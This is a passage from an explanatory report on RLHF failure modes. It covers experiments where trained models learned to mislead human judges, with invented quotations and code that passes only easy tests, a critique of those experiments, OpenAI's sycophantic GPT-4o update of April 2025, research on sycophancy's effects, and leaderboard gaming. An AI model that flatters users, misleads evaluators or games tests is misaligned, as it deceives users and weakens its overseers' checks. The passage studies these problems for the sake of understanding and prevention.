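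For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

| Task and reward | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after |
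|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs became harder to read and passed the judges' simple tests more often. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

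Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment when they tried to build on its code. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model received only the opening of each story, and in 86–88% of cases the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

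They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model that could process the full story, and gave the reward model the full story too. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned almost nothing.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judging. They also accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead. But their result means the original experiment shows only that a model learned to persuade when it had no means of being right and its judge had no means of checking. Developers can avoid that with a summariser by giving the reward model the source text, as OpenAI did in 2020, but it is harder to avoid with a chatbot that answers questions whose answers its labellers can't look up.

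The corrected experiment also supports basing rewards on fact-checking. So does a test by Wen and colleagues, who trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But the stories and programming problems came with known answers. A developer whose users ask for advice has no such answers to check against, and a checker that sometimes errs is another reward model that the model in training can learn to exploit.

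### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

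OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' clicks is 0.2 for the honest answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.64. If that share falls to 50% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

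Before OpenAI released the update, the results of automatic tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and users' approval could not reveal it, because sycophantic answers tend to please users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

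By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes concern testing, and OpenAI's account doesn't measure how well they work.

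### Whether users would choose the flattering version

Controlled experiments suggest that the users in OpenAI's trial were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. These answers also left them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

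*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone might click thumbs-up when told they were right to quit their job, then regret quitting a month later. A reward based on their later judgement of the answer would discourage such advice.

The easiest long-term signal to collect is whether a user comes back, but participants in the experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. A useful signal would have to record whether the advice turned out well. A company often can't observe that, and it may depend on many things besides the chatbot. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a trial of long-term feedback, so the idea is plausible but has no published results to support it.

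### Gaming public rankings

A public ranking based on votes gives developers another reason to optimise for approval. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it quoted a Chatbot Arena score for an experimental version of its Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download was different, so they could learn little from the score about the model they would be using.

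*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that the ranking's rules made such results easier to obtain. A few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Keeping only the best score is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and it raises the winning score even if the versions are equally good. If chance alone typically moves each score by about 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average.

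The same companies also had more data to train on. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data could improve results on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms, such as from 20% to about 42%. Part of that gain may be real improvement on the kinds of question Arena users ask, but it doesn't show that a model is better at anything else.

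Publishing every score would remove the advantage of private testing, but developers could still train for what voters like, and a high rank would still depend on who votes.

### Whose preferences the model learns

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a rate that very different patterns of judgement could produce. They might have been unanimous on 46% of comparisons and chosen at random on the other 54%. Or 84% of them might always have preferred one style of answer and 16% another. OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so nobody could tell from the training data whether disagreements reflected ordinary uncertainty or a lasting difference in taste.

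A weak KL penalty lets a model use one favoured style of answer almost exclusively. If 84% of labellers prefer one style, the ideal model at InstructGPT's penalty setting would use it practically every time, even if both styles were equally common before training. About one user in six would then almost always get the style they like less.

The GPT-4o episode suggests that asking users directly can be worse than asking labellers, even though critics often object that labellers are not the users. People have more reason to want agreement when the question is about their own lives. The comparisons studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest this. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one when a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim, such as defending unkind treatment of a friend.

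| Dataset | Who judged | Preference for agreement with unjustified claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users, on their own conversations | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining that they were the user | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of differing values | −2.3 points |

The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the choice of judges may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who wants a chatbot to correct its users should be wary of training mainly on those users' votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative judges and rebalancing the comparisons to give enough weight to cases where the user needs correcting. They base both recommendations on existing comparisons, so a developer would still need to train a model on the new mixture and check that it corrects people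 more often without becoming needlessly disagreeable.
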